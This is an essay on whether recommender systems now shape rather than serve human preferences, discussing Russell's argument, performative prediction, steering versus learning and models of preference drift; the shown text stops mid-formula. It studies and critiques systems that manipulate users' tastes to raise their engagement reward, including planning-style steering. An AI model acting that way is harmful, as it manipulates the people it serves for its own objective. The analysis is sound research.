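# The prior breach problem: have recommender systems already reversed how human preferences form?

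## The question and where it comes from

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon depend on one. The usual account is that people have wants, and the system learns those wants from their behavior and then serves them. On this account, a woman's feed fills up with videos about baking bread because she likes baking bread and the system inferred this from her clicks.

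The suspicion is that recommender systems now mostly shape people's preferences rather than respond to them. Someone may bake bread because her feed kept offering it, and the same may be true of enough people, on enough subjects, that what people want has become largely a product of what the systems select. Critics have said much the same about television and cable news, but recommenders choose separately for each person, adjust to each person's responses, and work toward a number that the platform measures. They could conceivably become good at changing people without anyone at the company intending it.

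From outside, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, since both predict a user who watches what the system offers.

### How a recommender works

Companies keep many details to themselves, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence across platforms:

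1. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules.
2. A cheap, fast model cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 that the user might plausibly care about.
3. A larger model predicts how the user would respond to each of these candidates. A formula turns the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts by score.
4. A last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one author does not take up the entire top of the page.

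The formula in the ranking step is mostly a weighted sum of predicted engagement, meaning measured responses such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on authenticity, reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues. Its engagement terms are:

$$1 \cdot P(\text{like}) + 3 \cdot P(\text{comment}) + 10 \cdot P(\text{share}) + 4 \cdot (\text{expected dwell time})$$

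Dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. Other terms subtract points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, because no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, two posts have equal expected dwell time. The first has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, for a weighted total of 0.18. The second has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a comment and a 2% chance of a share, for a total of 0.36. The system ranks the second post higher, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. In practice, Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare as worth 30 likes, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The company then realised that viral posts were much more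 likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the weight to 1.5.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its code than most platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version and found that it gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and adds up the predictions. The release leaves out the weights X uses, so outsiders can see which responses the system predicts but not how much each one counts towards a post's score. In its notes on the May 2026 code release, X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) now judges relevance from the user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on. The system therefore relies very largely on a record of behaviour.

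### Behaviour as evidence of wants

Economists call what a person seems to want, judging by their choices and actions, a revealed preference. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. A stated preference is what the person says they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the weaknesses of both. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change their answer. They also act with limited time, knowledge and self-control, so their behaviour may not reflect what they want. The paper cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour cannot reveal both their preferences and how well they act on them without some assumption about what counts as rational. For example, someone who eats cake every night may want cake, or may want to stop but keep failing.

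The industry relied on behaviour anyway. Netflix based its million-dollar prediction contest of 2006 on star ratings, which are stated preferences, but *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) says the company later found engagement and retention more useful for its business. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs up or down because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos.

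Brown shows how little a single entry in that record reveals about a person's preferences. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he had no preference between the two. He may think it a waste of time and wish he were watching the one he skipped, or something different from both. He may have hated it and kept watching. Or his spouse may have started talking to him, and he was not watching at all. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case, and he will likely be shown more videos of that kind. Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices do not reliably reveal preferences, and his argument applies with more force here because pausing on a video is barely a choice. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural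 signals in aggregate over-represent fast, emotional reactions relative to considered ones.

All this would be a problem of measurement, and no more than that, if wants stayed put while the system measured them. They may not, because of the feedback loop: recommendations affect behaviour, and the behaviour then trains the next recommendations. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the user's side of the loop as

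$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the user's internal state at time $t$ and $y_t$ is the content that the system recommends. The ordinary picture amounts to assuming that $y_t$ makes no difference to the part of $x$ that consists of wants. Each turn of the loop then gives the system a better estimate of something fixed. If $y_t$ does make a difference, the system is partly learning about its own past effects, and from the logs alone it may look as though its estimates are improving.

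That recommender systems might change what people like is not a strange idea. Franklin and colleagues review evidence that preference and behaviour cause each other, and that people often come to like something after doing it. Researchers at Facebook (2021) modelled users who drift slightly toward recommendations that already suit them, and studied when a recommender would amplify that drift until it became harmful. But they assumed the drift, and the size of any real drift is in dispute.

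Recommendations can change what people pick without changing what they prefer. A viewer can watch a different film tonight because it sat at the top of the page and still want the same kinds of film as before. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the company's recommender adds over other reasonable ways of filling the screen. This is an effect on choice, so it isn't enough to show that preferences changed.

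### Russell's claim and the challenge to it

The best-known version of the suspicion comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell considers the algorithms that select content on social media, typically to maximise clicks. He argues that they do this by changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable, rather than by finding items users already like. In his account, a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm therefore learns to change its environment, in this case the user's mind, in whatever way raises its reward. Russell stresses that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but he lists among the consequences the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European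 Union and NATO.

The premise that recommenders maximise click-through was already dated. According to Narayanan, YouTube had replaced click-through with expected watch time in 2012 because optimising for clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. This weakens the argument only slightly, since a predictable viewer is as useful for watch time as for clicks. The argument depends more on whether extreme views make people predictable, and on whether training would lead a system to raise its score by making users more extreme. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Russell co-wrote, ties the incentive to long-horizon optimisation, which means training a system to maximise the sum of future rewards and not only the next response. Whether deployed systems are trained that way is a separate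 question.

The challenge came in April 2021, when Zach Freitas-Groff posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as effectively as they can. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system can and must do what Russell describes, but was surprised by the claim that it is happening now. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so with present algorithms any gain from doing it would be hidden by noise in the data and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like to click on.

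Freitas-Groff also distinguished between changing what people want and informing them that something exists, a distinction that matters for much of the later evidence. Someone introduced to a YouTube channel they had never heard of may watch a dozen more of its videos. Recommending the channel can therefore increase viewing even if the viewer's preferences stay the same. He read Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want even when their information is held constant, and asked whether anyone had empirical evidence of that. Someone asked the same question in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with an overlapping readership.

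Narayanan's figures give some support to the point about noise. On most platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is under 1%, and even on TikTok it is only a little over 5%, because people are "just not that predictable". The figures are from 2023, and nobody knows what they would be among people who had never used a recommender, so they cannot refute Russell. Still, if making users predictable was the best strategy for recommenders, about a decade of ranked feeds had not made users very predictable.

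The replies to Freitas-Groff raised two difficulties that remain unresolved. One commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation of the same facts that doesn't involve predictability. On this account, people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and seeing it makes them more extreme. To separate the two explanations, reallyeli asked whether training would still favour a model that serves extreme content if that content did not make anyone more predictable, and guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. That seems right, and it weakens Russell's account of why recommenders change people. He could still be right that they do, since users also become more extreme under the simpler explanation.

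The other difficulty is separating information from preference. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, called the line between them thin and asked which side a division over abortion would fall on. Freitas-Groff's proposed experiment has the same problem. He would expose only one of two groups to a recommender, then put both in the same environment and see whether the exposed group had become more predictable. He admitted that a difference between the groups could still come from what the exposed group had learned rather than from a change in what it wanted.

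### Why the timing matters

Influence has reversed when a system's selections are the main cause of what its users come to want, and those wants serve the system's objective. A prior breach is a reversal that happened before the safeguards meant to prevent it existed. Researchers use other names for related ideas, including "induced preference shifts" (Carroll and colleagues) and "preference pollution" (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*).

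A breach had time to occur before the European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022. Amazon had a large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, and the social media platforms followed in the 2010s. The act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including recommenders, and, as Bekavac and Mayer note, to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user.

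Most proposed safeguards assume that recommender systems have not already changed how people's preferences form. Carroll and colleagues, for example, want designers to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it, and to judge whether those shifts would be undesirable. Any such check needs a baseline for how preferences would have developed without that recommender, and the easiest baseline to obtain is people's current preferences. If earlier recommenders have already shaped those preferences, a new one could pass the check by keeping them unchanged.

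Repair also requires someone to work out what people would otherwise have wanted, or to create conditions in which their wants can change again. Someone must also decide whether people who are content with their present tastes need any repair. But if no reversal has happened, an attempt at repair would interfere with tastes that people formed in the ordinary way.

Three questions need answers. What would have to be true of users and of the systems for influence to count as reversed? What do the experiments on tastes, opinions and regret show about whether it has? And what protection makes sense, given the strength of the evidence?

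## What would count as a reversal

What a woman wants on Monday affects what she clicks that day. Her clicks affect what the feed shows her on Tuesday, and what it shows her may affect what she wants on Wednesday. Every influence runs forward in time, from wants to recommendations and from recommendations to later wants, and this was as true in a platform's first week as it is now. The loop therefore never had a single direction, from user to system, that could have undergone a reversal. Whether the user or the feed seems to lead depends on whether the account starts on Monday or Tuesday.

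Economists ran into the same difficulty long before there were feeds. In 1924 Frank Knight compared wants to a channel and economic activity to the river running through it. The channel fixes where the river runs at any moment, but the river cuts the channel over time. Knight thought that economists could treat wants as given in the short run, though economic activity largely forms them in the long run. Both statements are true, and there is no date on which wants stopped directing economic activity and economic activity began forming wants. Dunn (2010), in *The management of specific demand*, quotes Knight's passage at the head of a chapter on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith.

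A claim of reversal has to be about relative strength and selection rather than direction. Relative strength is how much recommendations affect wants compared with everything else that forms them. Selection is what decides which wants get formed. A feed that picked items at random would still introduce people to hobbies, perhaps on a large scale, but the hobbies would follow no pattern that served anybody.

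### Four grades of influence

It helps to separate four claims that people tend to run together when they say that a system shapes what its users want.

1. Feedback: the system has some effect on its users' wants.
2. Dominance: its effect outweighs the other sources of those wants.
3. Steering: the wants it produces are those that serve its objective.
4. Persistence: the effect outlives the system.

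Reversal requires both dominance and steering. Feedback is a precondition for both and is easy to meet. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe the user and the recommender as two coupled systems, each taking the other's output as its input, and require only that the recommender's output make a nontrivial difference to the user's internal state. Persistence matters separately because it determines whether people's wants would go back to what they were if the recommender were gone.

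"Grades" makes this sound like a ladder, where anything that reaches one rung has climbed the rungs below it. Familiar cases show otherwise.

| | Feedback | Dominance | Steering | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend with strong taste | Yes | Sometimes, on one subject | Hardly | Often |
| A school | Yes | On some subjects | Yes | Yes, if it succeeds |
| An advertiser | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Doubtful |
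| A feed | Likely | Open | Certain for what it shows, open for wants | Open |

A man shares a flat for two years with a friend who plays free jazz every evening. The man would never have cared for the music otherwise, and he is still buying the records ten years after the two lost touch. The friend's influence on this one subject was both dominant and persistent, but it wasn't steering, because the friend played what he liked and would have played it to anyone. A rough test for steering is whether changing the objective changes the resulting wants, and the friend had no objective to change.

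A school can meet all four grades, which makes it an awkward case for the definition. Few people come to enjoy Latin poetry without a teacher, the school means them to enjoy it, a different curriculum would have produced different tastes, and the taste may last for life. It seems better to accept that influence can meet all four grades and be fine than to change the definition to exclude schools. Most people are comfortable with schools because their aims are public, somebody answers for them, and the poetry is supposed to benefit the pupil. A school that taught children to adore the ruling party would also meet all four grades.

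Advertising is an example of steering without much dominance. A soft-drink company chooses its advertisements to make people want its drink, but it competes with other drinks, with habit and with the drinks people grew up with.

A feed's training objective certainly governs what appears on the screen. Whether it also governs what people want is an open question, and the answer probably differs by subject. The feed may explain nearly all of people's interest in a short-video dance craze but probably little of their wish to have children. A claim that feeds dominate how preferences form therefore has to name the subject, the people and the period.

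A further problem with dominance is that causes don't always divide into shares. Suppose videos about bread create a want only in people whose grandparents baked. Neither the videos nor the grandparents would have produced the want alone, so each seems responsible for all of it. A workable approach is to compare how much the want changes in two cases. In the first, the rest of a person's life stays fixed while the feed varies across the versions a platform might realistically run. In the second, the feed stays fixed while the rest of life varies across its ordinary range.

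Comparing current users with one another can't show how much recommender systems have shaped their preferences. If everyone had the same feed, it would explain none of the differences between people, even if it had shaped every one of them.

### Galbraith, Hayek and the wants that producers make

The dispute over whether suppliers create the wants they satisfy is much older than recommender systems, and the arguments in its best-known round fit the four grades fairly well.

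Economists of the 1950s defended ever greater production on the grounds that it satisfied people's wants. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, objected that this defence fails if production creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons give a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. There would be every reason to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred them up further, getting rid of some demons might serve him better than getting more goods.

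Galbraith described two routes by which this happens. The passive one is emulation, in which one person's purchase becomes a neighbour's wish. The active one is advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, he wrote, is "to create desires". He named the whole thing the dependence effect, and concluded that nobody could any longer assume a society to be better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. He also put a limit on it. A hungry man needs no one to tell him about food, so persuasion works only on people far enough from physical need that they don't already know what they want. (Someone who opens an app to see what is on it fits that description rather well.)

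Galbraith (1967) described a mechanism for such a reversal in *The New Industrial State*. In his "accepted sequence", instructions flow from the consumer to the market to the producer. In the "revised sequence", the producer manages what consumers buy. Large firms have to do this because they commit capital and technology years before the first sale and can't leave that sale to chance.

Galbraith acknowledged that consumers can still reject persuasion and force producers to adjust, so the two sequences, consumers directing producers and producers shaping demand, exist side by side. Demand management works "not on the individual but on the mass", so anyone with enough determination can opt out, but too few people will do so to change the overall result. He mocked critics who reasoned that because advertising did not work on them, it did not work. Someone who claims that recommenders shape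 preferences can give the same reply to a user who points out that she ignores her feed.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, answered the earlier book in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He granted that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from those around them. But he argued that this doesn't make the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and he had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. If learned wants were worthless, literature and all the other arts would be worthless too.

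Hayek's other argument is that no single producer has the power to determine what consumers want. Knowing what is on offer is one of many influences on people's wants, and each producer tries to use it to its advantage. Producers exert this influence jointly but without coordination, and how far any one of them succeeds also depends on what the others do and on much else in the consumer's life. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

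Of the grades, Hayek and Galbraith agree on feedback. Hayek even grants dominance to the social environment as a whole, but he denies that any particular producer achieves it, and hence that anyone's steering gets very far. Galbraith's 1958 chapter is open to this reply because it puts emulation and advertising under one name, and nobody steers emulation. The 1967 book is harder to answer because it claims steering of the population in aggregate and expressly allows for refusal. Neither man says much about persistence, though Galbraith thought that without constant persuasion people might have lost interest in acquiring more goods, which suggests he thought the effect needed continual upkeep. The Austen argument concerns how much a want should count once someone has it, rather than any of the grades, so it would stand even if a single company had produced every want in the world.

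Hayek's reasons for confidence apply less strongly to recommenders. He relied on competition among sellers, but a recommender ranks the offers of all the sellers on its platform. Two bakers who compete for attention there don't dilute the influence of the system that orders both their videos, although rival platforms and life offline still do. He also argued that even a consumer under pressure from only one producer would soon feel the much more powerful example of his fellows. That example protects people less if they see a good part of it in the same feed, ranked by the same formula. Neither point shows that a recommender dominates anything, but together they mean that whether Hayek's denial holds depends on how much influence the recommender has.

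### A small tilt, kept up for a long time

A simple model shows how the amounts might work. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't describe any real platform. Let $p_t$ be the share of a person's interest that goes to some topic, say baking, in week $t$. Let $s_t$ be the share of her feed about baking, and let $x$ be the share towards which the rest of her life pulls her. Then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-a-b)\,p_t + a\,s_t + b\,x$$

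where $a$ is the weekly pull of the feed and $b$ the weekly pull of everything else.

Suppose the feed matches her interest exactly, so that $s_t = p_t$. The terms in $a$ cancel, leaving

$$p_{t+1} = (1-b)\,p_t + b\,x$$

and her interest drifts to $x$, where it would have gone anyway. The feed changes nothing in the long run, however large $a$ is. A person can be very responsive to her feed and still end up wanting what the rest of her life would have led her to want.

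Now suppose the feed shows slightly more baking than she currently cares for, so that $s_t = p_t + c$. Each week adds $ac$ to the previous equation. Her interest stops moving when the pull back to $x$ equals the push from the feed, that is, when $b(p-x) = ac$, which gives

$$p = x + \frac{a}{b}\,c$$

If $a = 0.08$, $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the ratio $a/b$ is 4, so a tilt of 5 percentage points becomes a shift of 20 percentage points. Someone whose life would have led her to give baking 10% of her interest gives it 30% instead.

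The 5-point tilt moves her interest by 20 points because the feed adapts to her, staying 5 points ahead as her interest rises. A television channel that showed a fixed 5 points more baking than $x$, and did not adapt to her, would move her by $ac/(a+b)$, or only 4 points. Personalisation accounts for the difference. It also makes the shift hard to notice, because an engineer who compared the feed with the user's interests would find a gap of 5 points every week and might reasonably call that a good match.

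The grades depend on different parts of the formula. There is feedback if $a$ is above zero. Steering depends on why $c$ has its value, which might be that baking videos keep people watching. Dominance depends on $x$ as well. If her interest in baking would have been 10% without the feed and is 30% with it, the feed accounts for two thirds of that interest. A shift from 40% to 60% is also 20 points, but the feed then accounts for only one third.

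Persistence depends mainly on $b$. When the tilt stops and the feed goes back to matching her, the gap between $p$ and $x$ closes by 2% a week. After seven weeks, roughly the length of the experiment on X discussed under political opinion, only about 13% of the shift is undone, or 2.6 points out of 20. Undoing half takes about 34 weeks. A researcher who checked after seven weeks would have trouble telling this from a permanent change. A short trial of the same feed would also make it look nearly harmless, because the first seven weeks of the tilt move her by only 2.6 points.

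If she deletes the app, the gap still closes by 2% a week, because a feed that matches her perfectly was already having no effect on her preferences. A feed set to show $x$ would close the gap by 10% a week and undo half the shift in under seven weeks, but someone would have to know $x$ to set it.

The model treats $x$ as fixed, which favours Hayek's argument. Suppose half the pull from the rest of her life comes from friends who use the same system and have shifted as far as she has. Then only half of $b$ still pulls towards the original $x$. The shift doubles to 40 points, and half of it takes about 69 weeks to undo. Hayek expected the example of her fellows to offset a producer's pressure, but in this case it adds to that pressure.

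Real people are more complicated than this, partly because they get bored. Dean and colleagues give a toy model in which the user's attention span decays unless good videos replenish it, and a sufficiently tired user might respond to more baking by wanting less of it. The larger gap is in measurement. The same researchers reviewed models of how recommenders and users affect one another and found that most of the work is about anticipating or controlling effects on society, which leaves a lot of room for work that monitors those effects in practice. We can't get the values of $a$ and $b$ for a real viewer of a real feed from the algebra. If $a$ is a tenth of $b$, the same tilt produces a shift of half a point, which is too small to worry about.

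Tests for persistence can also mislead, because an intervention can have lasting effects on the recommender system as well as on the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a short-video platform that wanted to encourage users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform temporarily boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In the campaign week, late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for several weeks after the boost ended.

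Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender rather than to a change in the users. In their explanation, it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to collect the evidence it needed to correct itself. The boost made the content more likely to reach their feeds, they responded to it, and the system updated its estimate of what they liked. When the boost ended, their feeds did not go back to what they had been. On this account, the users already had the taste before the boost, so this would be a case of preference discovery.

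The finding still makes persistence hard to measure. The researchers' evidence that the feeds shifted towards related content fits their explanation, but it can't exclude some change in the users as well, because the recommender that had learned from the campaign stayed in place. To show that an effect persists in people, an experimenter has to end the intervention and also remove or reset the system that learned from them. The experiment also shows why the definition of steering should not require intent, since a campaign meant to reduce engagement unintentionally raised it.

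### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers have a more general framework for loops of this kind. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt used the term performative prediction for cases in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of this research, gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the borrower to repay. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a hospital predicts that a patient will return, it may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient from coming back.

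In the usual theory of machine learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ tries to predict data from a fixed source. In performative prediction the source depends on the model. Deploying $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and the model's expected error, called its performative risk, is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $z$ is an observation and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about it. The parameters appear twice. A company can lower its error by predicting people better, or by choosing a model under which people become easier to predict. Russell's worry about social media is about the second.

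A model in such a setting is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives back the same model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe such a model as shaping the data so that its own predictions look optimal in hindsight. They proved that a wide class of learning methods reaches stability however people respond to the predictions, provided the learner picks at random among the models it has produced. These are "no-regret" methods, whose average error approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight.

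A recommender that has stabilized may therefore have helped to create the tastes it predicts. Stability means only that new data no longer changes the model, whereas an optimal model has the lowest possible error once everyone's reactions to it are taken into account. A stable recommender need not have moved people toward the tastes that would be most profitable, so a feedback loop can be strong even when the recommender does little to steer people.

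A newer version of the framework lets the world change for other reasons too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round $t$ as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ stands for whatever the deployed model does not affect, such as seasons, market forces or new policies. Its weight, $\alpha_t$, ranges from 0, where all the data depends on the response to the model, to 1, where none of it does.

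The formula is perhaps the closest thing in this literature to a definition of dominance, but dominance requires both a low $\alpha$ and a $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that responds strongly to $\theta$. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ barely changes when $\theta$ changes, the model has little influence even at $\alpha = 0$. In Lee and Zrnic's result on how retraining converges, the factor that matters multiplies $(1-\alpha_t)$ by $\epsilon$, a bound on how strongly people's data responds to a change in the model. Their framework leaves out persistence, because the data in each round depends on the currently deployed model and not on earlier ones, though other researchers have built versions with memory. It also takes $\alpha$ as given, so it clarifies what someone would have to estimate but doesn't provide the estimate.

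### How far a platform can move its users

A related quantity is closer to something one can measure. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, set out to capture how much a firm can change the people who use its service. Let $z(u)$ be some fact about user $u$ as things stand, and let $z_f(u)$ be the same fact if the firm took action $f$, such as a change to its ranking algorithm. Write $m_f(u)$ for the expected distance between the two, that is, how far action $f$ would move user $u$. With $n$ users, performative power is

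$$P = \sup_{f}\ \frac{m_f(1) + m_f(2) + \dots + m_f(n)}{n}$$

A platform's performative power is the most that any action available to it would change users' behavior, on average. For example, suppose three viewers watch 5, 2 and 0 hours of political video a week, and would watch 6, 2 and 3 hours under a different ranking. The changes are 1, 0 and 3 hours, an average of about 1.3. If no other available ranking would change their viewing more, the platform's performative power over political viewing is about 1.3 hours a week.

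Hardt and colleagues use this to distinguish learning from steering. A firm that learns takes the data as given, while a firm that steers chooses its model partly for the data the model will bring about. They prove that what a firm can gain by steering, beyond what it gains by learning, is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power, so a platform that can't change its users much has little reason to try. This gives some support to Freitas-Groff's doubt that the gain from changing people would stand out from the noise, but only where performative power is small. A firm can also steer without planning to. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on different users and keeps the one that does better, among the ways of optimising for outcomes after people have responded.

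In a simple market model by the same researchers, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power of this kind. Competition and outside options reduce it, and with two firms that are perfect substitutes it can fall to zero. In a separate part of the analysis, firms that collude regain the monopolist's power. The competition result is close to Hayek's argument in mathematical form, with its assumptions made explicit. Users in the model move at once to whichever firm serves them better, but people do not so readily leave a platform that holds their friends and ten years of photographs. The model also covers people who adjust their behaviour to win a favourable decision, such as video makers who tailor their clips to the ranking, so its lessons for viewers' tastes are suggestive at most.

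*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a direct measurement on search engines, using a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page became visible. The setup took about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign in their feedback that they noticed. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

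Position strongly affected which results people clicked. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. Quality also mattered, since Google's top result drew more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

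These small changes had large effects, but on clicks rather than on what people want. Someone looking for a train timetable clicks the first plausible link and has no lasting preference among timetable sites. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also had to assume that the arrangement of one search did not affect behaviour in later ones, which is sensible for search but rules out lasting effects from the start. Performative power is also a capacity to cause change. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that the concept can be used to ask whether a platform could plausibly cause a change, or to measure the effect of something the platform actually did. Only the second use could show that a reversal has taken place.

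The definition leaves $z$ open, so it need not be clicks. A researcher could let $z$ be what people choose several months after leaving a feed, when they all face the same menu. That would measure an effect on later choices and test whether it persists, though some of the effect might still come from people having learned what was available. It would also be far more expensive than counting clicks, and in the tilt model even several months would be too short to see most of the recovery.

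## How a recommender could change what people want

A recommender could change what people want in three ways. The change may be a side effect, when people grow fond of what they see often and nothing in the system favours the change. It may come from selection, when a company tests many versions of its recommender and keeps the best-scoring ones, some of which score well because they have changed what their users want. Or it may come from planning, when a system trained on long-run reward learns to change users now in ways that bring more clicks later.

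Each story explains differently why the woman's feed fills up with baking videos. In the side-effect story, she watches a few because they are pleasant, and a few months later she is a keen baker. In the selection story, engineers tested two ranking formulas for a month and kept the one whose users came back more often, without knowing that those users came back because its recommendations had led them to take up a hobby. In the planning story, the system shows her videos she doesn't yet care for because, in its data, people who sit through a dozen of them go on to watch for hours.

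Russell's argument is about planning, which a system trained only on the next click has no incentive to do. Such a system can still change what people want as a side effect, and the company that runs it can still select for versions that do.

### Taste follows exposure

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a simple mathematical version of the side effect. They describe a user's taste as a list of numbers, $p$, and each item as a matching list, $q$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives $p \cdot q$, which measures how much the user likes the item. After each recommendation her taste changes by the rule

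$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

where $\eta$ is how impressionable she is. The sign $\propto$ means that the new list is then rescaled to length 1, so only the mix of interests matters. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it. If she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

For example, suppose her taste is $p = (0.8, 0.6)$, where the first number stands for comedy and the second for history. The system shows her pure comedy, $q = (1, 0)$, with $\eta = 0.1$. Her liking for the item is 0.8, so the rule adds $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ to the first number, which gives $(0.88, 0.6)$. Dividing by the length of that list, 1.065, gives about $(0.826, 0.563)$. She now likes comedy slightly more and history slightly less, although the system showed her nothing bad about history.

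If the system keeps showing the same item, her taste is about $(0.961, 0.278)$ after ten views and $(0.994, 0.111)$ after twenty. Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the general result for a fixed item:

$$\frac{1}{(p_t \cdot q)^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{(p_0 \cdot q)^2} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so $p_t \cdot q$ approaches 1 if she liked the item at all to begin with, and −1 if she disliked it. Her taste vector therefore converges to the item's vector or its exact opposite. This still happens, but more slowly, if each exposure counts for less than the one before.

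In this model, a recommender needs almost no information about its users. It can show a user any item she likes even slightly, because repetition makes her love it. Dean and Morgenstern describe a procedure that picks one of two contrasting items at random, shows it for a while, and switches to the other if the responses are negative overall. Its total shortfall from perfect ratings grows only with the logarithm of time. The procedure detects only which of the two items the user initially leaned toward, but an engineer who saw her ratings climb would probably conclude that the system had learned her taste.

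They also find what they call mode collapse. If the system keeps showing each user the available item closest to their taste, the tastes of everyone near that item converge on it, and the differences between them disappear. Earlier work on the same rule found that a population splits into two opposed camps when everybody sees the same content. With personalised content it can form many clusters instead, so a platform could avoid polarising its users and still make them less varied. Drawing items at random from a suitable mix can keep a user's taste roughly unchanged, but the system must first estimate that taste by showing her items, and each item changes it a little.

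How much of this applies to people depends on the rule. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers either borrow such rules from existing literature or learn them from data. Dean and Morgenstern borrowed theirs from the study of opinions. Their rule leaves out boredom, which they acknowledge would work in the other direction. It also leaves out any effect like the rest of a person's life pulling her back, which limited the shift in the tilt model.

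In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Suppose the system shows an item again and again. The user's interest in it will eventually make arbitrarily large swings if there is always a chance that it will rise further when above some level and fall further when below that level. Interest will go to one extreme and stay there if three more conditions hold: each step has a limited size, strong interest tends to grow by at least some fixed amount per step, and strong dislike tends to deepen by at least some fixed amount per step.

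A simpler version from the same paper shows what the result turns on. Let interest $\mu$ follow

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + m$$

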